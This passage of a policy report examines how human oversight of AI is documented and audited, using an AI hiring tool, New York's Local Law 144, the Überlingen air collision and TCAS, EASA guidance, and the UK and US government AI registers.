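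The manager might notice a garbled transcript, ignore the score, watch the recording and invite the applicant. Having dealt with her case, she assumes the technician's dashboard will show any wider pattern. The technician sees that the figures are within bounds and assumes managers are correcting the odd bad score. Neither investigates why certain applicants keep getting bad transcripts. The compliance officers probably won't either, because their monitoring duty on the form is to judge whether reported problems are fairness issues.

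Gaube and colleagues attribute the discovery to documenting "roles and decision thresholds", but the published form has three roles and no thresholds. The technician watches for benchmarks that are out of bounds, but the form doesn't give the bounds. All the overseers intervene at their own discretion and document their work by reporting to one another. The form also doesn't specify whose decision stands if the technician and the compliance officers disagree about stopping the tool. The team may have discussed thresholds and left them out of the published version, but an auditor would need them in writing to check them.

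Two of these entries would be much easier to check if they looked like this:

| Published entry, in short | Rewritten entry | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers decide on interventions at their own discretion | If the warning tool estimates that over 15% of words are wrong, the hiring manager disregards the score, watches the recording and logs the decision and reason the same day. If managers log five such cases in a week, or one group's invitation rate falls below 80% of the highest group's, the technician starts an investigation within two working days and remains responsible for it until a fix passes testing | Whether each recording above 15% has a logged assessment; how long the technician took to start investigating |
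| The technician and the compliance officers can stop the evaluation module | Either can stop it without the other's consent. Only the head of compliance can restart it, after the technician has tested it and signed the results. Until then, managers assess every recording themselves and recheck applicants rejected since the fault began. Last practice stop: 3 November | Software permissions; the log of stops and restarts; signed test results; records of rechecked applicants |

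The figures are invented. A real employer could set the first threshold by adding noise to clear recordings and finding the error rate at which scores start to fall. Since the warning tool may miss some accents, managers should also watch a random sample of recordings that triggered no warning.

The second entry favours caution, because one person can stop the tool but restarting it takes two. A department with vacancies to fill may dislike that rule, but it is better than working out who has the final say while the tool is rejecting applicants.

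### Questions that call for evidence

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with more detailed prompts. Developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped write it for providers whose recruitment systems use another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The toolkit divides the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Most of those on human oversight would also suit the video interview tool.

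Punzi and colleagues want developers to answer with evidence such as test results or system documentation. But their table of suitable evidence covers only seven questions, and many of the others, as worded, could be answered with a yes or a short description.

| Subject | Question that calls for evidence | Question that a statement could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the output | How does the provider verify that deployers interpret it correctly? | Have overseers had enough training to recognise the risks? |
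| Human control | How does the system log and trace overrides? | Does a human remain in control of individual decisions? |
| Automation bias | How, and how often, does the provider test whether people can interpret the output? | Does the interface help to reduce automation bias? |
| Stopping the system | What records show that the deployer suspended use without undue delay? | How does the stop procedure work? |
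| Measures left to the deployer | Are they feasible, and by what documented method did the provider decide this? | Has the provider identified proportionate measures? |

The questions in the middle column are better because they point an auditor to existing records, such as a log or a test report. An employer could answer every question in the right-hand column on the day it bought the system.

Questions on three topics would improve the hiring form. The first is how the employer handles disagreements between people reviewing the same case. The second is who must be notified of a risk and in what order. Including these notification questions would help keep people from assuming that someone else will act. The third is what happens to applicants the system had already processed when someone stopped it because of a malfunction.

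The toolkit is weaker on whether oversight works. It has 40 questions on Article 14, the AI Act's article on human oversight, but none covers the share of wrong scores that recruiters catch. The evidence table includes only one of these questions, about tools for interpreting outputs, and the suggested evidence is the output of those tools. That would show that recruiters received an explanation, but not that they could use it to spot a wrong score.

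Some providers will also be unable to produce the evidence. Punzi and colleagues point out that the maker of a language model only has to give high-level information to companies that build on the model, while fuller documentation goes to the authorities. A provider asked whether it can see the whole scoring process may therefore have to answer no. Contracts could require the model's maker to share more, but a small recruitment company has little bargaining power with a large AI developer. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the toolkit with users in real recruitment settings.

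### New York's disclosure law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) has been in force since July 2023. It requires an employer that uses a covered hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects, or scores highly, people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

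In the invented example above, the non-native speakers' ratio is about 0.6 (20% ÷ 34%). The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. But a Local Law 144 audit doesn't include first language as a category, so the main failure on the hiring form would appear in the audit only if it also affected particular ethnic groups. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

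The larger problem is who decides which tools the law covers. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

According to the hiring form, the manager can ignore any score. An employer using this tool could claim that the score counts for no more than the CV and conclude that the law doesn't apply. Another employer that used the same tool but invited applicants strictly in order of score would have to publish an audit. Employers therefore have an incentive to claim that their managers exercise judgement, and those that make this claim don't have to publish anything that would help an outsider check it.

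### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to measure how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They checked company websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a keen applicant might. The researchers then reviewed the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any errors.

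The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample favoured companies that recruit Cornell graduates. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, have decided that its tool isn't covered, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One reported that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

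The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and didn't post it. Withholding a bad result makes financial sense for an employer. The researchers calculated that the city's fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

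A later search by Gerchick (2025) had found 44 audit reports by early November 2024, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

*Null Compliance* recommends that such laws cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers post their audits in one public repository. The first change matters more, because without it the repository would omit every employer that had exempted itself. The EU AI Act already takes a similar approach, classifying a recruitment tool that profiles applicants as high-risk no matter how much weight a manager gives its score.

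### The audit of the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

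When *Null Compliance* came out in 2024, its researchers knew of no complaints to the department. This is weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants often can't tell that a tool scored them, and most of those who called 311 would apparently not have managed to file a complaint.

Public records are of little use if the officials who read them don't know what to look for. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

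The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training and written procedures. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though their firm performs bias audits and so has an interest in giving that advice. In a November note, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale also expects more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. That forecast is about the department in general, so it doesn't show that hiring tools will be a priority.

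The most useful commitment is to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. An inspector could then ask for a list of recent applicants with their scores and the manager's decisions. If the manager invited almost everyone who scored above 70 and nobody who scored below it, the employer would struggle to argue that the score was only a minor factor.

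## Air traffic control: authority shared by people and machines

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots when to climb, descend or turn. Control centres keep detailed logs of controllers' actions and conversations with pilots, but these logs don't establish who has authority when a controller and an automated system disagree. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Germany after a controller and an on-board safety system gave opposite instructions, and the written rules didn't make clear which one the pilots should follow.

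### The completed form

The form by Gaube and colleagues covers AI tools that forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of conflicts and recommend ways to resolve them. A recommendation may solve one conflict and create another, or the tool may lack information that the controller has.

Controllers oversee these tools while using them, checking each recommendation before acting on it. They can accept, modify or override the recommendation, or ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it. They can also disable the function and work manually, or refer the problem to technical staff. An auditor could sort logged decisions into these categories, whereas the hiring form leaves interventions to the overseers' "own discretion".

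Supervisors watch several sectors, the blocks of airspace that individual controllers handle. They can split a busy sector or merge quiet ones, so they manage the controllers' workload as well as the software. Engineers and developers review performance at regular intervals, such as weekly or monthly, and after safety incidents. Compliance staff work separately from operations and can demand evidence or suspend a system or a person.

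The air traffic control form is the fullest of the four published forms, even without the headings it adds to the template, mainly because the team had so much to describe. Air traffic services already had logs, incident reports, backup systems and compliance departments before anyone proposed the template.

The form is weaker on authority than the head CT form. It has no authority entry for systemic oversight, so a reader can't tell whether an engineer who finds a serious fault may withdraw the tool. It is also inconsistent about real-time oversight. One entry lets both controllers and supervisors disable a malfunctioning system, while another leaves decisions about switching systems on and off to supervisors. The form lists unclear responsibilities between these two roles as a risk.

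### Replaying an incident

Engineers need to know what produced a bad recommendation before they can correct it. The form therefore includes logs of the steps behind each prediction, such as the wind estimate and the aircraft's assumed performance, and tools that replay incidents.

Suppose a tool predicts that two aircraft will pass safely, but a controller sees them converging and steps in. Engineers replay the prediction and find that the wind estimate was wrong by 30 knots, which could shift an aircraft's predicted position by 10 nautical miles over 20 minutes. If the tool warns of a conflict when they rerun it with the correct wind, they have found the cause; otherwise, they have to keep looking.

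The form also records AI errors that don't lead to a safety incident. This is one of its best features, because engineers would otherwise have no record of the mistakes that controllers catch.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels, near the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

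Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, under the control of a centre in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. The two TCAS units coordinate their first instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS applied fixed rules to calculated flight paths and did not learn from data, but the case is still useful for AI oversight because the Tupolev crew had to choose between a human controller's instruction and a machine's.

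The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend at 21:34:49 UTC. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official function on that flight, pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The Tupolev kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose crew followed TCAS. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32.

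The controller didn't know about either TCAS instruction, because the system didn't transmit them to the ground and he didn't hear the Boeing crew report theirs 13 seconds before the collision. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

### What the rules said

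The crews' rules came from several places, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards.

| Document | What it said | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air | Pilots remain responsible for the action that best averts a collision, including one based on TCAS | Didn't say whether TCAS or the controller came first |
| ICAO technical annex | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction | Appeared among technical specifications |
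| ICAO flight procedures | Pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" | Left the choice open |
| ICAO air traffic procedures | Controllers must not redirect an aircraft after its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre | Depended on a radio report arriving in time |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Pilots must follow TCAS, but it is a "backup" to air traffic control | Pilots could conclude that the controller came first |
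| Tupolev flight manual | Lookout and controllers' instructions matter most; TCAS is an additional aid | Gave the controller priority |
| US aviation authority's circular | Follow TCAS at once, with narrow exceptions | Had no legal effect on either aircraft |

The Tupolev operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The crew could therefore cite written rules both for obeying the controller and for refusing to. The Boeing operator had based its training on the clearer US circular.

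One answer to this criticism is that authority was never in doubt. A comment in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) says that the pilot in command had full authority and responsibility to choose the best course of action. That was legally accurate, but it was little help to the crew, who didn't know that the other aircraft had received an instruction to descend. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but noted that they have no better basis for it than TCAS.

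Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes an earlier warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people between them almost collided in nearly identical circumstances. Albright also argues that Americans were unfair to put the blame squarely on the Russian pilots, given how little guidance ICAO had provided.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS precedence, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The new rule removed the ambiguity, but crews could still disobey it. In a later incident, which Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, a crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and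 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Is infeasible oversight almost unheard of?

Gaube and colleagues' form states that "infeasible oversight is almost unheard of" in air traffic control, except during a serious failure such as unusable control systems, when many organisations switch to basic backups. The form includes no figures to support this. An accident in 2002 shows that oversight can become almost impossible while the main systems are still running, although one accident can't disprove a claim about how rare such cases are.

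Zurich had two controllers on duty that night. One went to rest at about 21:15, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other controlled the whole airspace from two workstations with different radio frequencies and covered some of the supervisor's duties. He then had to guide in a delayed Airbus that neither had known about when his colleague left.

Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors and had switched the radar to a fallback mode, which removed the visual warning of conflicts. The controller didn't know the warning was gone, and nothing on his screen showed it. An audible alarm sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

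The technicians had also turned off the main phone lines, and the backup line had a fault. The controller spent part of the last few minutes trying to phone the airport where the Airbus was due to land. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had warned them more than two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to call him. Three extra staff were in the control room to help with the technical work, one of them specifically to support him, but he didn't know what their tasks were.

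The same controller had been involved in a loss of separation in May 2001, also while working alone, but managers could easily have taken the lack of accidents on earlier nights as proof that one controller was enough. The form's evaluation metrics include incidents, late arrivals and AI errors, but not how often a controller works alone or without an alert. Those figures would be better evidence that oversight is feasible, because a centre could act on them before anything went wrong.

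### Which fields would have exposed the problem

The table shows what an honest team might have entered in the Dagstuhl template before the collision.

| Field | Possible entry in June 2002 | Would it have exposed a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Controllers instruct pilots; pilots have the final say | No. Both statements were true |
| Rules and procedures | Titles of the ICAO documents and flight manuals | Only if someone compared the texts |
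| Coordination | Pilots report TCAS manoeuvres by radio | Partly. It shows that a controller could contradict TCAS without knowing |
| Decision protocols | What pilots do if TCAS and the controller disagree: no agreed answer | Yes, if the team thought to ask |
| Technology failure modes | No visual conflict alert in fallback mode | Yes, but only the missing alert |
| Personnel | Two controllers on the night shift | No. The roster didn't show that one of them rested |

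The template's field for decision protocols is the best place to show the conflict of authority, but its prompt covers only predefined rules or human judgement. To record the conflict there, the team would have had to include the cockpit in its description and think of the disagreement without being prompted. A direct question about who prevails in a disagreement would have been more reliable.

Gaube and colleagues' own form omits TCAS, which shows how easily a team can miss this. A controller could accept an AI tool's recommendation and pass it to a pilot just as TCAS issues the opposite instruction. Under today's rules, the pilot should follow TCAS. The form should include this rule and explain how the controller would find out about the conflict and what to do next.

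### What aviation regulators now ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules and guidance for AI in aviation. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that they ask applicants to describe the human role, along with the system's limits, data, test evidence and monitoring, before discussing how to approve it. It also suggests questions for the authorities:

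- How does the applicant deal with alerts, explanations, override and training?
- Can people realistically perform the role assigned to them, both in routine work and when something goes wrong?
- If the automation is advanced, who answers for what it decides or does?

The second question is the most useful addition to the template. In Zurich, an accurate answer would have had to cover a controller working alone in fallback mode during maintenance. However, EASA's list is a starting point for discussion and doesn't prescribe a form or specify what evidence would show that a role is realistic.

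EASA also classifies AI by how much it does without people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems run with little or no human intervention in real time. The air traffic form is hard to place on this scale. It describes tools that recommend changes for controllers to accept or reject, which suggests Level 1, but its entry on autonomy reads "can work completely autonomously". An applicant would need to specify the level for each function, because a controller who approves a course change needs different powers from one who must stop a change already under way.

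EASA is preparing more formal requirements. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on the first part of a two-stage proposal, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. The draft specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and could supply some of the detail that the Act leaves to aviation law. EASA's terms of reference for this work list controller licensing among the related regulations, so the work may eventually affect what overseers must know as well as how companies build the software.

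In June 2026 EASA also released a draft concept paper for a ten-week consultation. The draft extends the agency's earlier guidance to Level 3, where an overseer may have no chance to step in before the system acts.

### What other industries could copy

A written rule of precedence takes almost no effort to write, but the machine shouldn't automatically take precedence in other industries. TCAS has priority because pilots have seconds to act and it coordinates with the other aircraft. A credit officer who disagrees with a model has time to check the applicant's documents, so a bank could reasonably let the officer prevail.

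Hospitals, banks and employers could also replay doubtful cases, but they would have to record what the overseer saw. Even Zurich's recordings left out the output of the fallback radar display. The BFU recommended equipment that could fully reconstruct each controller's display and settings. Similarly, a bank that stores only a model's score can't show whether the officer's screen also displayed a warning.

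Backup arrangements need practice as well as documentation. Zurich's controllers took periodic knowledge tests, but these were multiple-choice, with manuals allowed, no time limit and no practical part. The BFU called for simulator training in handling emergencies. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it hadn't been running its controller training and safety management properly. A radiology department could practise working without its AI tool for an afternoon, at much lower cost than simulator training.

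Some of aviation's advantages are harder to transfer. Controllers form a small profession and need a licence, so a regulator can set training requirements for all of them. Hiring managers are far more numerous and do not need a licence. Controllers also learn within minutes whether two aircraft stayed apart, while lenders and employers may wait years for feedback on their decisions or never get it.

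Certification is the other big difference. Aviation software needs formal verification, hazard analysis and extensive safety documents, and most air traffic organisations monitor changes carefully. New versions often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. An employer whose vendor updates a scoring tool every month couldn't match all of this, but it could run last month's interviews through the new version and investigate any large changes in the scores before switching.

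## Public records of oversight: the Fabric repository and government registers

An oversight record describes one system, usually in the words of the organisation that runs it. When many organisations fill in the same fields, readers can compare the answers and count the fields left blank. Fabric, the research repository that the credit and car insurance examples come from, allows this on a small scale. The UK and US governments run much larger registers. US inspectors have also checked how one department decided which of its AI tools needed safeguards.

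### Twenty systems in one format

Jorgensen and colleagues sent more than 80 invitations over five months, as well as messages to mailing lists, and collected 20 AI systems in active use. Eight of the systems are in health and two are in finance. Public bodies run 12 of the 20.

Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. Usually one researcher asked the questions while another drew a diagram of the workflow, which the practitioner corrected as they talked. The researchers then wrote a summary for the practitioner to approve.

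They rated every system on two scales. The human oversight scale describes what a person can do about the system's output:

| Level | Definition | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | The AI output is the final output | 4 |
| Conditionally autonomous AI | The AI output can be final under set conditions; otherwise a person decides | 4 |
| Human-approved AI | A person must approve the AI output before it becomes final | 5 |
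| Human-led with AI assistance | A person may use the AI output as part of a larger piece of work | 7 |

The institutional oversight scale describes the rules and habits around the system. Its five levels, from weakest to strictest, are:

- **Ad hoc practice:** a developer or user decides. The organisation behind a writing assistant, for example, chose the least restrictive filter setting.
- **Organisation best practice:** the organisation or a team settles on a way of working, such as having radiologists read high-risk scans first.
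- **Organisation policy:** the organisation makes a practice compulsory, such as requiring several boards to sign off a mental health tool.
- **Industry standard:** the industry or a standards body sets the practice, as with clinical safety standards for health software.
- **Regulation:** the law requires it, as with radiation rules for X-rays.

All four autonomous systems fall under regulation, but data protection is the only kind of law listed in all four entries, and the entry for one health tool lists no other kind. Data protection law mostly governs how an organisation handles personal information, so complying with it is weak evidence that a risk score is correct.

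The researchers' summary also doesn't quite match their entries, which are the better source. They report that every conditionally autonomous system except the car insurer's follows ad hoc practice, the weakest level. But the entry for a call centre assistant lists three kinds of regulation, and the one for a data-linking tool lists a company policy.

The human oversight labels need even more careful reading, because they depend on where the researchers consider the workflow to end and whom they count as the human. The researchers label the mental health tool "autonomous", even though it turns a patient's answers into a report that a clinician then reviews with the patient. Another tool sorts patients at general practices by urgency and lets them book appointments without reception staff. It is labelled "human-approved", although the entry mentions no staff member who approves the result.

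The highest level, human-led, includes two public chatbots, one for family court users and one for a local council's residents. In both, the human in charge is the user. Users can ask again or request a member of staff, but the lack of knowledge that led them to the chatbot may also keep them from spotting a wrong answer. Under the definition that Gaube and colleagues use, these users are not overseers.

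### What the diagrams revealed

Some practitioners realised only midway through the interview that their system contained more than one model. One of these systems assesses older adults with limited mobility. The user performs 12 exercises on camera with a physiotherapist present. A first model turns the video into a moving skeleton, and the physiotherapist checks its quality and can ask for a new recording. A second model, based on fixed rules, turns the skeleton into a risk score and a report for the user, which nobody reviews.

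Without the diagram, the practitioner could have written "a physiotherapist supervises the session and checks the AI output". That would be accurate, but a reader would probably assume the physiotherapist checks the risk score. The Dagstuhl template consists of tables, so teams that use it would benefit from drawing the workflow first and marking each point where a person looks at something.

Most of the practitioners could name regulations or standards in their own field but no best-practice guidance on AI governance. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that the guidance either is lacking or doesn't reach the people who need it. The second possibility matters for anyone who audits by reading policies, because a policy staff have never heard of won't affect how they oversee a system.

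Fabric can't show how common any of these arrangements are. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and through referrals, and people whose systems would embarrass them had little reason to take part. Practitioners described their own systems, and most of the organisations are anonymous, so readers can't follow up with them. The interview questions covered who makes the final decision and whether users can override the AI, but not how often users override it or how many cases they handle. The researchers acknowledge that they can't conclude whether the oversight works.

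### The UK register

A government register at least names the organisation. In the UK, public bodies publish records on the government's website using a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. When a parliamentarian asked about a register of AI systems across government, the responsible minister pointed to the ATRS in a written answer from February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

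The form's section on decision-making has six fields, including "Human decisions and review" and "Appeals and review". An early version of the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* defined the first as "the decisions that people take in the overall process, including human review options". The form also has a field for how often people use the tool, which the Dagstuhl template lacks.

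The UK government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes model answers for an invented council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Admissions staff "sense check" the allocations, schools can review their own, and a director approves the result. Staff can override the algorithm, and the council counts overrides and successful appeals. Parents have two weeks to appeal, but they are likely to succeed only if the council misapplied its admissions criteria.

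This answer is good by the standards of most oversight records because it covers who reviews, what power they have and how people can object. It leaves out how many staff do the checking and what a sense check involves. At five minutes per child, the checks would take 250 hours, and a reader can't tell whether the council has that much staff time.

Real entries may be less detailed than the model answer. The guidance recommends about 150 words for the whole decision-making section, or 25 words per field, but the model answer on human review alone is almost 90 words long. A department that keeps to the recommended length will have little room for more than a stock phrase.

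According to Computer Weekly, the Department for Work and Pensions says that after a medical matching tool suggests a profile for someone claiming a sickness benefit, an "agent performs a case review" to decide the claim. But the department's own risk assessment acknowledges that an agent might simply accept the suggestion. The risk assessment is much more useful to an auditor than the description of the review.

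### How complete is it?

The number of ATRS records has grown quickly. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reported 36 new records in the few months to May 2025. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, later gave a total of 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

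The government also met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March that year. Because the departments drew up the list themselves, meeting the target doesn't show how many tools they overlooked. The list also excluded the public bodies attached to each department.

The register probably has gaps in health, because the standard is compulsory for central government departments but only encouraged in the wider public sector. A minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2026) that NHS trusts decide locally which AI tools to adopt. Even for the NHS's national data platform, a written answer on the UK Parliament website describes only "plans to publish" its AI uses. A patient may therefore find nothing in the register about who checks the AI reading of her head CT scan.

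The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also allows public bodies to withhold sensitive information and sets out the steps for handling it. It sensibly recommends publishing a partly redacted record with a brief explanation rather than no record. According to the policy, too much detail about a fraud detection tool could help fraudsters, but a department can usually still explain how staff use the tool in making decisions.

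### The US inventory

US federal agencies, apart from the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, must list their AI uses every year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies must answer nine extra questions about risk for each fully deployed system they class as "high-impact".

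| Subject | UK record | US inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of outputs | "Human decisions and review", free text | No field; related questions cover operators' training and independent review of the system |
| Fail-safe | No field in the decision-making section | "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", multiple choice |
| Appeal | "Appeals and review", free text | "an established appeal process", multiple choice |
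| Volume of use | "Frequency and scale of usage", free text | No field |

The multiple-choice answers are easy to count but contain little information about oversight. An agency can confirm that a fail-safe exists without explaining what it does or who can trigger it.

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. Sources differ on how many agencies contributed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56. The total isn't comparable with the UK's because the inventory includes office software, research projects and systems still in development.

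Agencies classed 445 of the entries as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallied their answers on safeguards:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures look worse than they are, since the 445 seem to include pilots and systems in development, for which agencies didn't have to answer. A blank also doesn't mean the safeguard is missing. Brookings gives a fairer measure by looking only at deployed high-impact systems, but more than 85% of those still lack some of the required information.

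An entry can have every field filled in and still be vague. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool simply as "text". The inventory can also lose detail over time. A former White House adviser told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more about its risk management in 2024 than in 2025 (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

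### Who decides what counts as high-impact?

Each agency classifies its own systems. Under OMB's rules, a system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. According to FedScoop, agencies listed 110 systems that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Some agencies also removed the high-impact label from systems around April 2026, when they had to either apply the required safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using them.

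Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category. Nine were law enforcement systems at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

This rule perversely lets agencies use the presence of a human reviewer as a reason not to document the review. If an official reads the AI's output before deciding, the agency can argue that the official's judgement is the principal basis for the decision, in which case it has no duty to answer the questions on monitoring, fail-safes and appeals. New York employers can avoid the city's hiring law with a similar argument about their managers. A test of whether the AI forms any part of the decision, which the former adviser suggested to FedScoop, would be much harder to evade.

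Agencies have good reason to want some limit. If every AI-drafted email counted as high-impact, staff would spend their time on paperwork and readers would struggle to find the systems that matter. OMB already lets agencies report 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings, in a single list. It could keep that exemption and still require answers on any system that informs decisions about individuals.

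### A note-taking tool and its unlisted rival

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, has the most high-impact systems of any agency. One of them, Ambient AI Scribe, drafts notes for the medical record from the audio of a patient's appointment. The department classed it as affecting rights and safety in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025.

That classification is the most informative part of the entry for judging oversight. It means the department must test the tool before use, monitor it, train its users and provide extra human oversight. But OMB requires answers on fail-safes and appeals only for fully deployed systems, and the department was still piloting the scribe during the recent inspection, so it could leave those fields blank.

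VA staff may also use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. They can paste in an appointment transcript and ask for a clinical note, which is much the same task as the scribe's. The department did not class either tool as high-impact.

The department's inspector general, who is independent of its management, examined this difference in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, June 2026).

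| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use | Drafts notes from appointments | Draft notes and summarise care, among other tasks |
| Classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing | Required before use | No central evaluation of the prompts staff write |
| Human oversight | Extra oversight and accountability required | Left to each user |
| Finding repeated errors | Feedback loop and a way to detect patterns | No way to identify notes that AI helped to write |

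Nobody could measure how much staff used the chat tools for clinical work, so the inspectors looked at an application where staff shared their prompts. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. VA leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rightly rejected this, because a search engine finds existing pages, while the chat tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record.

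A search of the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, though it would look good in a register. The system had no category for AI, and staff who report an incident may not know that a chat tool wrote the note involved. The department's patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a formal decision.

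The prompts came from staff who chose to share them, so the proportion of clinical prompts may be higher or lower in ordinary use. The inspectors describe no case of a chat tool harming a patient. They cite a study in which AI-written clinical notes omitted 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious enough to affect care, or about six per 1,000 relevant sentences. The rate for the VA's tools could be quite different, and there is good evidence that the department had no way of knowing it.

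One VA leader defended the approach by saying that federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". OMB does tell agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, and the department could hardly test every prompt its staff might write. But it could test a standard prompt for clinical notes, which would cover the most common clinical use the inspectors found.

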